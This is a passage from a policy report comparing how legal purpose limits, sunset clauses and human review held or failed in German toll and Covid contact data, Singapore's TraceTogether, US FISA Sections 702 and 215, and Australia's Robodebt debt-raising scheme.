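When the German government later prepared to let a federal agency calculate tolls itself, its *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2021) expressly extended the strict purpose limit to the data the agency would handle. The bill also required the operator to anonymise position data as soon as the system had worked out which toll roads a truck had used, and to delete the data within 120 days. It loosened one rule by allowing anonymised data to be used for statistics in general, not just business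 statistics.

The limit appears to stand in 2026. The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Viertes Gesetz zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025), dated 1 December, did not change the paragraph containing the ban. Toll Collect tells its customers in *Data protection* that the law strictly prohibits it from passing the data to third parties.

The same 2025 law did give toll inspectors more data. For example, they can now read every change in some devices' operating status over the previous ten hours, along with the time and place of each change. The system's authority has therefore grown through new data, one of the four ways described earlier, while the limit on its purpose has held. Police and ministers wanted to go beyond that limit, but this required an amendment, which they did not get.

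### Singapore's promise and the older police power

TraceTogether was Singapore's contact tracing system during the Covid-19 pandemic. People used a phone app or carried a small token that registered other devices nearby, so that health officials could find people who had been near an infected person. According to a parliamentary speech published by the opposition Workers' Party (2021), several ministers gave blanket assurances from at least mid-2020 that the data would be used only for contact tracing.

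On 4 January 2021, Christopher de Souza, a member of parliament, asked whether the police would use TraceTogether data in criminal investigations. Minister of State Tan replied that the Criminal Procedure Code empowered the police to obtain any data for that purpose, including TraceTogether data (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). CSIS's *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust* pointed out that the same power covered SafeEntry, the national check-in system, and BluePass, a tracing device for migrant workers.

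Existing law gave the police this access. Under section 20 of the code, an officer who considers computer data "necessary or desirable" for an investigation can issue a written order for a copy. Asia Law Network's *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?* reproduces the wording and notes that TraceTogether's privacy statement changed on the day of Tan's answer. By then the police had used the data in one murder inquiry.

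The next day, Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for Singapore's digital programme, told parliament that he had forgotten about the code when he gave his assurances. K Shanmugam, the minister for law and home affairs, said the same day that the police used the data only for very serious offences. But this restriction was not yet in legislation and depended on police discretion, according to The Online Citizen's *TraceTogether data may be produced in court if relevant to case* (2021).

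On 8 January the government admitted an "error in not stating" that the code applied to the data. In the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), it promised legislation to formalise the new assurances. The leader of the opposition, Singh (2021), described the error in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures)(Amendment) Bill on Investigatory Exceptions to TraceTogether* as a failure to realise that section 20 applied. That version is the more worrying one because, if the ministers were sincere, they had made a public commitment without checking whether existing law allowed them to keep it, and for months nobody in the government corrected them.

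In February 2021 parliament limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious offence, including terrorism, kidnapping and serious sexual offences. TODAY's *TraceTogether data use* (2021) reported that Balakrishnan took full responsibility for the mistake but also argued that it would be "unconscionable" to inhibit police work. The new law allowed police more access than the original promise but less than section 20, since an officer investigating a burglary could no longer demand the data just because it seemed desirable.

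The original promise clearly did not hold, since the police broke it without any public decision. The February law is harder to judge, because it held only if the police wanted the data for a lesser offence and had to do without it, and such refusals seldom become public. The government retired TraceTogether in February 2023 and deleted the identifiable data it had, apart from records connected with the murder case.

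### Mainz: a statute that police got around

The German app Luca let restaurant guests register their visits with their names, addresses and telephone numbers. Since November 2020, Germany's infection protection law had barred police from using such contact data by allowing authorities to process it only for contact tracing.

A year later, a 39-year-old man suffered severe head injuries outside a restaurant in Mainz and died a few days afterwards. Investigators looking for witnesses asked the local health office for the guests' data. The office obtained the details of 21 people from the operator of the Luca app and passed them to the police, who questioned those people, according to *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft* (2022), a statement by Rhineland-Palatinate's data protection commissioner.

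*Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (Murphy, 2022) cites reports that the health office simulated an infection at the restaurant at the police's request. If so, the system had a technical limit of a kind, since it released guests' details for an outbreak but not for a police inquiry. But the health office could declare an outbreak, so the limit depended on the office refusing such requests.

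When the case became public in January 2022, the authorities involved admitted that they had used the data unlawfully. The prosecutors apologised, according to an agency report in The Local. The commissioner opened proceedings and said that the prosecutors and the health office had either not known the law or ignored it.

By March, the chief public prosecutor's office in Koblenz had reviewed the case and concluded that the access had been lawful after all. The state's justice minister reported this to parliament in *Nutzung von Corona-Kontaktdaten* (Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz, 2022), but he offered to explain the reasoning only in a confidential session, because the inquiry was still open and involved disciplinary questions.

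His report also covered the paper contact lists that restaurants used alongside the app. The Koblenz office approved police access to them in three other cases: an attempted killing in a bar, an attempted killing connected with an illegal street race, and a suspected theft by a gang. In each case, it weighed the guests' privacy against the seriousness of the offence and the usefulness of the data. The commissioner had described a ban with no such exception, but prosecutors replaced it with a balancing test, and even a suspected gang theft was serious enough to pass.

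In another case, someone threatened a witness in a Koblenz courthouse in October 2020. Investigators seized the contact data with a judge's order after the ban took effect in November. The chief prosecutor's office decided that the ban did not apply because officials had collected the data under earlier rules. This reading worked like a grandfather clause, although it protected police access to old data rather than an existing permission.

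The ban did affect the least serious case. A man had sexually insulted a waitress in a Mainz sports bar, and police identified him from the contact slip he had filled in. Prosecutors dropped the case because they considered the data unusable as evidence.

Police elsewhere seem to have followed the law more strictly. According to the Bayerischer Landtag, Bavaria's parliament, police there knew of no Luca cases. Their superiors had told them, in writing and in meetings, that the ban applied to them too. In July 2021, after an attempted killing, a bar owner in Bavaria gave officers a page of a guest list without being asked, and they did not use it. This account comes from the police themselves, but the comparison is useful because the same statute applied in both states.

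### Explanations for the difference

Writing a limit before a system exists may help, because nobody yet depends on the wider use, but these cases don't show that it is enough. No police unit had built its work around toll data when parliament strengthened the ban in 2004. But the original purpose limit was older, and it failed in 2003. The infection law's ban had been in force for a year when the Mainz police asked for the data. In Singapore, the problem was that the police power came first.

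There is better evidence for explicitly overriding other laws. The toll system allows something close to a before-and-after comparison, because the country, the data and the operator stayed the same. When the law only restricted the purpose for which the data could be used, a court found grounds to order a seizure. After parliament explicitly barred seizure under other statutes, the research service could find no legal route for the police, and ministers who wanted access had to propose an amendment. Singapore also fits this pattern, since the code applied to TraceTogether because nobody had exempted it.

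Even this comparison is weaker than it looks, because the ruling before the change came from one local court, and a higher court might have overturned it. Mainz also shows that a clear rule can fail in practice. The infection law was more specific than the code of criminal procedure, and the commissioner thought its meaning obvious, but the office holding the data still handed it over. A law that overrides the code seems to work only if whoever holds the data will refuse an unlawful request. Toll Collect could cite a sentence about seizure, while the health office was another public authority in the same city as the police, who were trying to find out how a man had died.

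The documented defenders of the toll limit are a data protection commissioner, a civil liberties group and some politicians. The haulage industry is organised and has commercial reasons to keep its routes private, and it may have lobbied behind the scenes, but its interests were mixed. The case that first opened the data concerned a stolen truck, and an owner in that position would probably want the police to have the records.

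The people who used TraceTogether had no such organisation, yet they obtained a law within a month. They could bargain because contact tracing works better when more people take part. Giam (2021), the member of parliament who questioned Tan further, warned in *TraceTogether and police investigations* that police access could reduce adoption and so weaken the response to the pandemic. Hauliers can't bargain this way because the toll is compulsory.

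Deletion periods explain little about why the toll limit held. In 2005 the law required immediate deletion as a general rule, but it let the operator or officials keep some data for three to six years for operations and checks. The 2021 bill's 120-day maximum for position data would leave plenty of time for a murder inquiry. Deletion mainly protects people against later requests and the build-up of a long history, whereas the investigators in Mainz wanted records of one recent evening.

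Ending the collection was more effective. Rhineland-Palatinate, the state that includes Mainz, stopped requiring restaurants to record contact data in early February 2022 and cancelled its contract with Luca. The justice minister then told parliament that there was no longer any practical reason to fear misuse. Germany can't protect toll data this way while it charges trucks by distance.

Three systems in two countries are too few to tell these explanations apart reliably. The toll was a permanent billing system, while the tracing systems were emergency measures that governments introduced in a hurry. Germany also has constitutional case law requiring parliament to define precisely how officials may use data that people must provide. That may have helped to protect the toll records, but it didn't prevent the seizure order in 2003 or the events in Mainz. The cases came to light because somebody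 asked a question or complained, so they don't show how often police obtained such data unnoticed. They reasonably support the idea that a purpose limit should expressly exclude general police powers, but only weakly support the rest.

### The five questions

Opening the German toll records to police takes an act of parliament, so an interior minister and later a justice minister had to argue for access in public. Singapore's ministers, by contrast, could change their promise in a day. Germany's parliament also controlled the infection law, but the two chief prosecutors in Rhineland-Palatinate, who were themselves subject to its ban, sent out circulars defining when access was still permissible.

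If nobody acts, the German ban on police use of toll data stays in force, so delay works against the police, as it would under a sunset clause. In Singapore, delay helped the police because Section 20 covered all data that no law had exempted. The government's promise to use the data only for contact tracing therefore needed legislation from the start.

All three limits depended mostly on stated rules. The toll rules also require deletion and anonymisation, and access to Luca data also involved the health office. In Singapore, the government was the custodian of the data that users submitted, as Tan told parliament, so a police request went from one part of the state to another.

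Whether people found out about a police search depended partly on how the police used the data. In Mainz they contacted 21 people, each of whom might wonder how the police had found them. A search that produced only a lead, or nothing at all, would leave far less evidence. In Singapore, the conflict between the promise and the law came to light only after a question in parliament.

The consequences of crossing a limit were mostly political. Singapore's government lost trust when it needed people to carry its devices. In Germany, politicians warned that the Mainz case would help protest groups opposed to all pandemic restrictions, according to DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022). Legal consequences were harder to find. The commissioner's proceedings could have led to sanctions, but the clearest consequence in the justice minister's report was that the case about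 the insulted waitress collapsed. The risk of losing evidence deters investigators who want a conviction. It is a weaker deterrent when they are looking for witnesses, as they were in Mainz, because the guests' testimony may be useful even if the list that led to them can't be used as evidence.

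## US surveillance powers with expiry dates: what sunset clauses did

The German ban on police use of toll data lasts until parliament repeals it, whereas US surveillance law often relies on sunset clauses. One such clause ended Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) on 12 June 2026, after Congress failed to renew it in time. Section 702 had let intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without a warrant. The collection did not stop, and it can lawfully continue until March 2027 because the law lets existing court approvals run for their full term.

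The National Security Agency (NSA) used Section 215 of the Patriot Act to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. An expiry date in 2015 helped end the bulk collection, and the section lapsed in March 2020.

### Foreign targets and American correspondents

Under FISA's original 1978 procedure, the government applies to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for permission to monitor a particular target. It has to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, dropped the individual application for foreigners outside the United States. Instead, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the court a certification describing the kinds of intelligence they want, along with rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching the collected data. If the court approves, officials can choose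 the targets themselves for up to a year and require telephone and internet companies to hand over the communications.

Section 702 allows surveillance on a far larger scale than the procedures that require a judge to find probable cause. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, estimates that there were 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, compared with 606 under the probable-cause procedures.

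Many foreign targets correspond with people in the United States, so the agencies collect Americans' messages too. An analyst can search the stored messages for an American's name, phone number or email address. The NSA's original rules forbade such searches, but in 2011 the court approved new rules that allowed them. The database already existed, so each search took little extra effort, which fits Volokh's account of how a first step makes the next one easier.

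The government argues that a search collects nothing new and may even help the person it concerns, for example by identifying the victim of a foreign cyberattack or clearing someone who shares a name with a terrorist. Critics reply that an investigator who wanted the same messages from an American's email provider would normally need a warrant.

Most of the criticism concerns the FBI, because it enforces criminal law as well as gathering intelligence. It receives only part of the collection, covering about 3% of targets in 2025, but it used to search that part very often. In the year to November 2021, the FBI made 2,964,643 searches for information about Americans, according to the Dayton Daily News. About 1.9 million of them came from one investigation into attempted break-ins at critical infrastructure. The number of searches then fell sharply, while the number of foreign targets kept rising.

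| Year | Section 702 targets (estimate) | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 246,073 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 268,590 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 291,824 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 349,823 | 7,413 |

CyberScoop's *FBI queries for Americans’ digital data drops* gives the 2022 target figure, and a government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), gives the FBI figures. The other target figures come from ODNI. The FBI's reporting year runs from December to November.

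The FBI column shows the number of search terms, not people. The FBI counts each term once, however often its staff reuse it, so a person searched under ten different terms adds ten to the total. It also counts all 50 searches in a batch of 50 even if only one concerns an American. Not every agency followed the FBI's trend. The CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center together reported 3,755 search terms for Americans in 2023 and 7,724 in 2025.

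### What Congress changed at each renewal

Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012 without major changes. The following June, journalists began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that described several of the agency's programmes. Congress didn't revise Section 702 until it next came up for renewal, in January 2018. It then required the agencies to adopt formal rules for searches, and the FBI to get a court order before looking at the results of certain searches in ordinary criminal investigations. The FBI never complied with the court-order requirement, according to *New ODNI National Security Transparency Report Reveals Steady Increase*, an article by the privacy campaign group EPIC.

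Section 702 was next due to expire at the end of 2023. Congress first put a four-month extension into the annual defence bill, then renewed the section for two years in April 2024, a few hours after the deadline.

The 2024 law requires FBI staff to give a written reason for each search for an American and get approval from a supervisor or a lawyer. It also requires FBI systems to leave Section 702 data out of a search unless the user chooses to include it. With narrow exceptions, the law bans searches meant only to find evidence of a crime. The Department of Justice must audit every FBI search for an American within 180 days.

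It's hard to say how much the law itself reduced the searches. They fell by 90% in the year it took effect, but they had already fallen by half in the year before it passed, and some of its rules made the FBI's own earlier reforms compulsory. The approaching vote may also have encouraged those reforms, since FBI officials knew they would have to defend the bureau's record to Congress.

The same law also gave the agencies more power by widening the group of firms that must assist them to include "any other service provider who has access to equipment" that is or may be used to carry or store communications. This wording was so broad that Congress had to exempt hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants. Read literally, it could cover a firm that only maintains another company's routers. Congressional leaders promised to return to the law's problems later. Restore the Fourth (2026),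 a campaign group, warned members of Congress not to rely on such promises again, saying the ones made in 2024 had fixed nothing.

Congress also added international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence. In February 2025 the court rejected the government's first drug trafficking certification because the rules protecting Americans' information were not explicit enough. The court approved a revised version in April.

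The 2024 renewal restricted one use of the data, but it also added a new purpose and covered more companies. When a power is about to expire, its critics can demand limits, but the government can also add its own requests to the renewal bill. Because Congress voted openly on these additions, they aren't function creep in Koops's sense. The growth in the number of targets is closer to it. That number rose by 20% in 2025, and the government didn't need a vote in Congress to add more.

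### A law that expired and surveillance that continued

The two-year renewal was due to expire in April 2026. Congress passed two short extensions, the first until 30 April and the second until 12 June. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator and longtime critic of the programme, initially objected to the second. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he let it pass in return for a promise from the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee to ask the government to declassify the court's 17 March decision approving the programme for another year.

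Wyden had reason to want the order published before the vote. The judge had found failures to follow the programme's rules, according to *Intelligence Court Finds Failures to Follow FISA Rules* (2026), a press release from the campaign group Demand Progress based on a report in *The New York Times*. The committee leaders sent their letter, asking for publication within 15 days. By early December the government had still not published the order.

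President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a federal mortgage official, to lead ODNI, and Democrats refused to extend Section 702, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). The House voted against an extension on 11 June, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). Section 702 expired the next day.

The surveillance continued because of a grandfather clause, although some supporters of renewal had warned that it would "go dark". The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that any order or directive already in force under Section 702 "shall continue in effect" until its own expiry date. The March approval runs for a year. It covers categories of intelligence, not a fixed list of people, so officials can apparently keep choosing new targets.

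The court had upheld a similar clause in 2008. Section 702's predecessor, the Protect America Act of 2007, expired the following February. Yahoo had refused to obey a directive issued under it. The court ruled that it could still enforce the directive after the law expired, and ordered Yahoo to comply. A higher court upheld the order without discussing the effect of the expiry. Congress later strengthened the wording of the grandfather clause, according to *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) by the Brennan Center, a policy institute that campaigns for a warrant requirement.

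Companies therefore had little reason to resist in 2026. The grandfather clause preserves their protection from lawsuits if they obey a directive, and refusing could cost them $250,000 a day or more. Going to court would probably not gain them much time either. The court has 30 days to settle such a challenge, Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center said in WNYC's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*. Telephone companies kept cooperating, according to the Washington Examiner's *Cellphone companies still collecting surveillance data on foreign threats despite FISA lapse*. A House Republican complained to the newspaper that this made the law very difficult to renew in the long term.

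That complaint points to an unexpected effect of the grandfather clause. Because the clause lets the agencies keep their power for nine months after the law expires, legislators have less to fear from a lapse and are more willing to allow one. The Brennan Center had told members of Congress before the vote that, for this reason, they did not have to accept a bill without reforms. If the surveillance had been about to stop at midnight, the House might well have passed the extension.

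The executive might also try to replace the expired power without Congress. On 6 June two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, asking him to have the agencies identify what intelligence they might lose and look for other ways to collect it. They also asked that the agencies draft, "if necessary", an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap.

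### The renewal talks in late 2026

In November the heads of ODNI, the CIA and the Department of Justice asked Congress to restore Section 702. They warned that delay would endanger people in the United States and troops abroad, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, a news summary dated 4 December 2026. The government also says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702.

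Democrats won both chambers in the 2026 midterm elections, and the new Congress meets in January 2027. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, has described a plan to attach the renewal of Section 702 to the annual defence bill before then, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). Jim Himes, a Democrat who is likely to chair the House intelligence committee in 2027, also wants Congress to renew it before January. He said that if Congress waited until early 2027, it would pass "a very different 702".

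*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports Wyden saying that he had never felt so close to achieving real reform. More than 25 civil society groups also opposed renewing Section 702 through the defence bill, because it would leave too little time for debate. They want to require investigators to get a court order before searching for Americans' private communications. On 18 November negotiators had not settled whether the bill would include Section 702, and the question was still open in early December.

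If Congress does nothing, the March approval will run out nine months after the sunset date in the law, and the government will lose a large part of the power. It will generally have to apply to the court for each target separately, which it could not do for 350,000 people. Many of them would not qualify anyway, because the older procedure requires probable cause that the person is an agent of a foreign power, while a Section 702 target only has to be someone likely to have or receive foreign intelligence.

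### Section 215 and the word "relevant"

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, let the FBI ask the same court to order a business to hand over records. From 2006 the government had to show reasonable grounds to believe the records were relevant to an authorised investigation. That year the court secretly accepted that the telephone records of practically everyone in the country met this test. The government argued that it could not know in advance which calls would lead to a terrorist, so it needed all the records to find the few that mattered. The NSA then collected the numbers, times and lengths of Americans' calls every day, but not what the callers said.

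By this report's test, the written boundary set by the word "relevant" did not hold, because officials and judges reinterpreted it in secret. The expiry date did not prevent this. Congress renewed Section 215 more than once while the programme was running, but the public and many of the legislators who voted did not know about the interpretation.

Snowden's documents revealed the bulk collection of telephone records in June 2013. A few weeks before Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that it did not authorise bulk collection. Senate leaders wanted to renew the section unchanged but did not have enough votes. It lapsed for about a day before Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which restored it but banned bulk collection. Telephone companies now kept the records, and the government had to request those connected with a specific search term.

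The leak and the court ruling did much to bring about this reform, but the expiry date determined what would happen if Congress could not agree. If Section 215 had been permanent, the Senate's leaders could have kept its broad wording by blocking every bill, but because it was due to expire, blocking reform meant losing the power.

The USA Freedom Act moved Section 215's expiry date to December 2019. In 2018 the NSA began deleting the call records it had gathered since 2015 under the narrower telephone programme, because companies had sent some that it had no right to receive. It stopped using the programme soon afterwards. Congress extended Section 215 by three months, to 15 March 2020. The House and the Senate then passed different renewal bills, President Trump threatened a veto, and the two chambers never agreed on a final version.

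The lapse was incomplete, because the old powers still apply to investigations that began before the expiry date and to offences committed before it. This is looser than the grandfather clause in Section 702, which ends with the last yearly approval, because an intelligence investigation can stay open for many years. The lapse also brought back a narrower law from before 2001, which covers the records of transport companies, hotels, storage facilities and car rental firms. ODNI reported that information collected under business records orders in 2025 contained 268,369 unique identifiers, such as account numbers, up from 63,260 the year before. Either the old investigations or the narrower law could be the basis for those orders.

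Usefulness probably explains part of the difference between the two sections, because an expiry date is more likely to end a power that its users can manage without. In 2014 an independent federal privacy board reported that it had found no case in which the bulk telephone programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Intelligence officials make much stronger claims for Section 702.

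### Whether sunsets restrain powers or help them pass

Lauenroth's *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (2025) argues that sunset clauses correct an imbalance between Congress and the president. Presidents tend to interpret security powers broadly, courts usually defer to them, and legislators avoid votes that might make them look weak. Congress generally needs two-thirds of both chambers to repeal a permanent power, because the president can veto the repeal. A power with a sunset clause ends if either chamber fails to renew it.

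Lauenroth applies this to the 2002 law that authorised the war in Iraq, which had no expiry date. In 2021 the House voted by 268 to 161 to repeal it, but the Senate did not vote and the law remained in force. If it had been due to expire that year, the same 268 members could have ended it by refusing to renew it, though some of them might have voted differently if they had known their votes would end the power.

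Lauenroth's evidence from Section 702 is weaker. The renewals of 2018 and 2024 passed with between 61% and 66% of the vote in each chamber, just short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Lauenroth suggests that their privacy protections might therefore have failed as separate bills. But this assumes that the president would have vetoed them, and it leaves out the new powers the 2024 law granted alongside the protections. Lauenroth also counted articles with "Section 702" in the title on *Lawfare*, a website about national security law, and found five in 2018 and 27 in 2023, when the section was coming up for renewal. Expiry dates seem to stimulate debate, at least among specialists, but the article counts don't show that this debate leads to better limits.

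The legal scholar Emily Berman had reached the opposite conclusion in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (2013), arguing that sunsets entrench the powers they are supposed to limit. An expiry date might help pass a law that would otherwise have failed, and later legislatures might then renew it routinely.

There is some evidence that sunset clauses help bills pass. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) describes Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel's analysis of 1,025 randomly selected bills from the 2007–2009 Congress. About 31% had some kind of time limit. Of those with a sunset, 13% became law, compared with 5% of the permanent ones. Fagan and Bilgel estimated that adding a sunset to a bill with no other time limit raised its chance of passing by about 60%. The estimate depends on their statistical model, since temporary bills may differ from permanent ones in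 other ways. Spending bills, for example, often have time limits and often have to pass.

Underhill and Ayres tested how sunset clauses affect individual opinion. In autumn 2019 they recruited 1,639 American adults online and showed each of them one proposed law. The law dealt with either drug overdoses or Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and had a liberal, neutral or conservative slant. The conservative drug law, for instance, increased the penalties for possession, while the liberal one legalised places where people could inject drugs with medical help nearby. Some participants read a version with no expiry date. Others read that the law would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it, or unless the health department certified that it had worked.

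Overall, neither kind of sunset made people more likely to support the law. But a sunset did make liberals more willing to support conservative laws, while it did not make conservatives more willing to support liberal ones. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect, because only one side compromised. They suggest that if legislators behave the same way, frequent sunsets could slowly make the law more conservative.

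That conclusion goes well beyond what this experiment shows. The participants weren't legislators, and the study was too small to give firm results for liberals and conservatives separately. The laws also had nothing to do with surveillance, an issue that often divides each party internally. Still, participants who read about a sunset thought Congress would be less likely to keep the law if it proved ineffective. This is relevant to Berman's argument because a sunset reassures people without protecting them if the review they expect never really takes place.

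Whether renewal becomes routine seems to depend on who wants the law to continue. The 2017 tax law had 23 sections lowering individual income taxes that were due to expire at the end of 2025. These expiry dates helped reduce the law's projected cost from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. A budget watchdog predicted that Congress would extend the cuts anyway, and in 2025 Congress made most of them permanent. By contrast, the federal ban on assault weapons expired in 2004, ten years after it became law, and its supporters have never restored it. Taxpayers would have noticed a tax rise, whereas most of the organised groups that cared about the weapons ban opposed it.

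Lauenroth argues that the charge of overreach mistakes a correlation for a cause. That may be fair for the original surveillance laws, which might have passed without an expiry date. But Section 702 fits Berman's view fairly well, since Congress renewed it three times while the number of targets grew. Section 215 supports Lauenroth's argument better than Section 702 does.

In both histories, deadlines achieved most when something had already gone publicly wrong. Sunset clauses seem to help legislators act on concerns they already have, but do little to raise new ones. The 2012 renewal of Section 702 came before the Snowden documents and changed very little. After the documents came out, with no deadline near, Congress took more than four years to revise the section. In 2015 a deadline came soon after the scandal, and Congress ended bulk collection. In 2026 Section 702 lost its majority because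 of the dispute over Pulte.

### What makes an expiry date effective

An expiry date needs to cover permissions already granted. Otherwise, officials can obtain a new approval shortly before the deadline and carry on. The court approved the Section 702 programme in March 2026, about a month before the law was originally due to expire, which secured the programme for most of another year. But ending every permission at once may frighten legislators into renewing the law. A reasonable compromise would be a short, fixed wind-down period in which officials could finish existing work but not choose new targets. The clause in Section 215 sets no end date for existing work.

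The review also has to examine how people use the power. Legislators could not properly review the bulk telephone programme while the legal interpretation behind it was secret. In 2026 they had to vote on Section 702 without a published version of the court's latest findings. The health department's certificate in the experiment suggests another approach, making renewal depend on evidence that the law has worked. But this would be a weak safeguard if the agency that uses a power also judged its success. The same problem can arise with time-limited permissions for AI, such as the Utah pilot described in the section on medical AI.

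Short extensions weaken a deadline because they let legislators skip the review without letting the power lapse. Congress used them in 2019, 2023 and twice in 2026, and each time the power continued on its existing terms. A deadline can still have an effect after an extension. Both sections eventually lapsed after one, and Wyden used the last extension of Section 702 to get a promise about the court's decision. But an extension should put those who want it at some disadvantage. The law could, for example, prevent an agency from adding targets until Congress had completed a full review.

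### The five questions

Only Congress can renew Section 702, by a vote of both chambers and normally with the president's signature, so the expiry date is much harder to change than the promises Singapore's ministers made about contact tracing data. The executive has more influence over how long surveillance continues after the deadline, because it decides when to apply for the yearly certification.

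If Congress does not act, the law expires on schedule, but the surveillance continues until the last approval runs out. Inaction therefore helped the agencies in summer and autumn 2026. It will begin to help their opponents in March 2027, which is one reason supporters of Section 702 want a vote before then.

The law's strongest enforcement tool is a daily fine that compels companies to hand over data. The limits on searches rely more on procedure, although FBI searches exclude Section 702 data by default, which is a modest technical limit. ODNI gives technical and policy controls much of the credit for keeping the number of searches below its earlier level.

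The court and the Department of Justice learn about many violations, but the public usually learns of them later, from yearly statistics and redacted court opinions. The people affected may never find out. In 2025 the government gave notice in only six criminal proceedings that it intended to use certain kinds of information from FISA surveillance.

An FBI employee who breaks the search rules now loses access to the raw data while the FBI reviews the case, and the 2024 law requires harsher consequences for repeated violations. Voters may blame legislators, by contrast, if they let a power expire and an attack follows. Legislators risk less by renewing it, because few voters will ever know that an official searched for their messages.

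## Australia's automated welfare debts: how the human check was removed

In the surveillance and location cases, officials gained new uses for data but still decided what to do with it. In Australia, the government removed most of the human reviewers from a system for checking welfare payments, and the system began to raise debts without them. Under this scheme, known as Robodebt, the government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019, with no legal basis for claiming it.

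The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that heard 115 witnesses, published its findings in July 2023. In the overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes described the scheme as "neither fair nor legal".

### From flagging discrepancies to raising debts

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, had compared its records with the tax office's for years. Sometimes an employer had reported more income than the recipient had declared. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of these cases each year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer required the employer to provide more detailed pay information. The department could raise a debt only after these checks. On the ladder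 of delegated authority, the computer system read data and recommended cases.

The comparison also produced hundreds of thousands of discrepancies that no officer had reviewed. A new government had promised to control spending, and in January 2015 its social services minister, Scott Morrison, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Officials seem to have assumed that the unreviewed discrepancies pointed to a similar number of debts. According to the Royal Commission, this was a poor assumption because a discrepancy doesn't necessarily mean an overpayment. Officers had also probably found most of the money already, because they took the worst cases first.

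The government expected a welfare package in its May 2015 budget to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by pursuing 866,857 possible overpayments from three past financial years. At the old rate, officers would have needed about 43 years to review them all, so the savings depended on pursuing them without an officer's review.

Under the new scheme, the tax office's figure was enough to establish a debt unless the recipient disproved it. The department sent a letter asking the recipient to go online and explain the discrepancy. Officials left the compliance team's phone number out of the letter because calls would cost money. Recipients might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. If they didn't reply, or couldn't explain the difference, the system averaged their income over the period the employer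 had given, calculated a debt and added a 10% penalty. The department could then deduct the money from current benefits, send debt collectors or take a tax refund. The system had previously made recommendations, but it now decided whether people owed a debt and took some of the action itself.

In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could have foreseen that the system would use averaging in most cases. They launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots. The last pilot stage had involved about 1,000 people, but the department now sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files its officers used to review in a year. By 27 January 2017, the system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with.

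The government twice extended the scheme to later financial years, up to 2017–18. A revised version that began in early 2017 accounted for 681,292 reviews, according to the Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission.

### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the financial year on benefits. They earn A$26,000 for the year. Averaging that over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each one, including the 13 in which they earned nothing.

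A simplified version of the benefit would pay A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The person truthfully declared no income and received the full A$500. On an income of A$1,000, the benefit would fall by 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450, leaving A$50. The system would therefore calculate an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. The penalty would bring the debt to A$6,435, although the person owes nothing.

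Averaging also makes their income look too low in the 13 fortnights when they were working, but this doesn't cancel out the error because they received no benefit in those fortnights.

If the employer had reported the exact dates of the job, averaging would have given the right answer, since A$26,000 over 13 fortnights is A$2,000 a fortnight. But employers only had to state the financial year. Averaging also works for people who earn the same amount all year, although they are less likely to need benefits. It is especially unsuitable for students, because the Australian tax year and academic year don't coincide, as Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, noted in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. A student who graduates and starts work halfway through the tax year is the example above in reverse.

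The Social Security Act 1991 already ruled out income averaging as a general way of calculating debts. It based benefits on a person's actual income in each fortnight, so that help would arrive when they needed it. Officers had used averaging before Robodebt, but only in limited circumstances, and often when the recipient agreed that the average matched their real pay.

### Why the law did not stop the scheme

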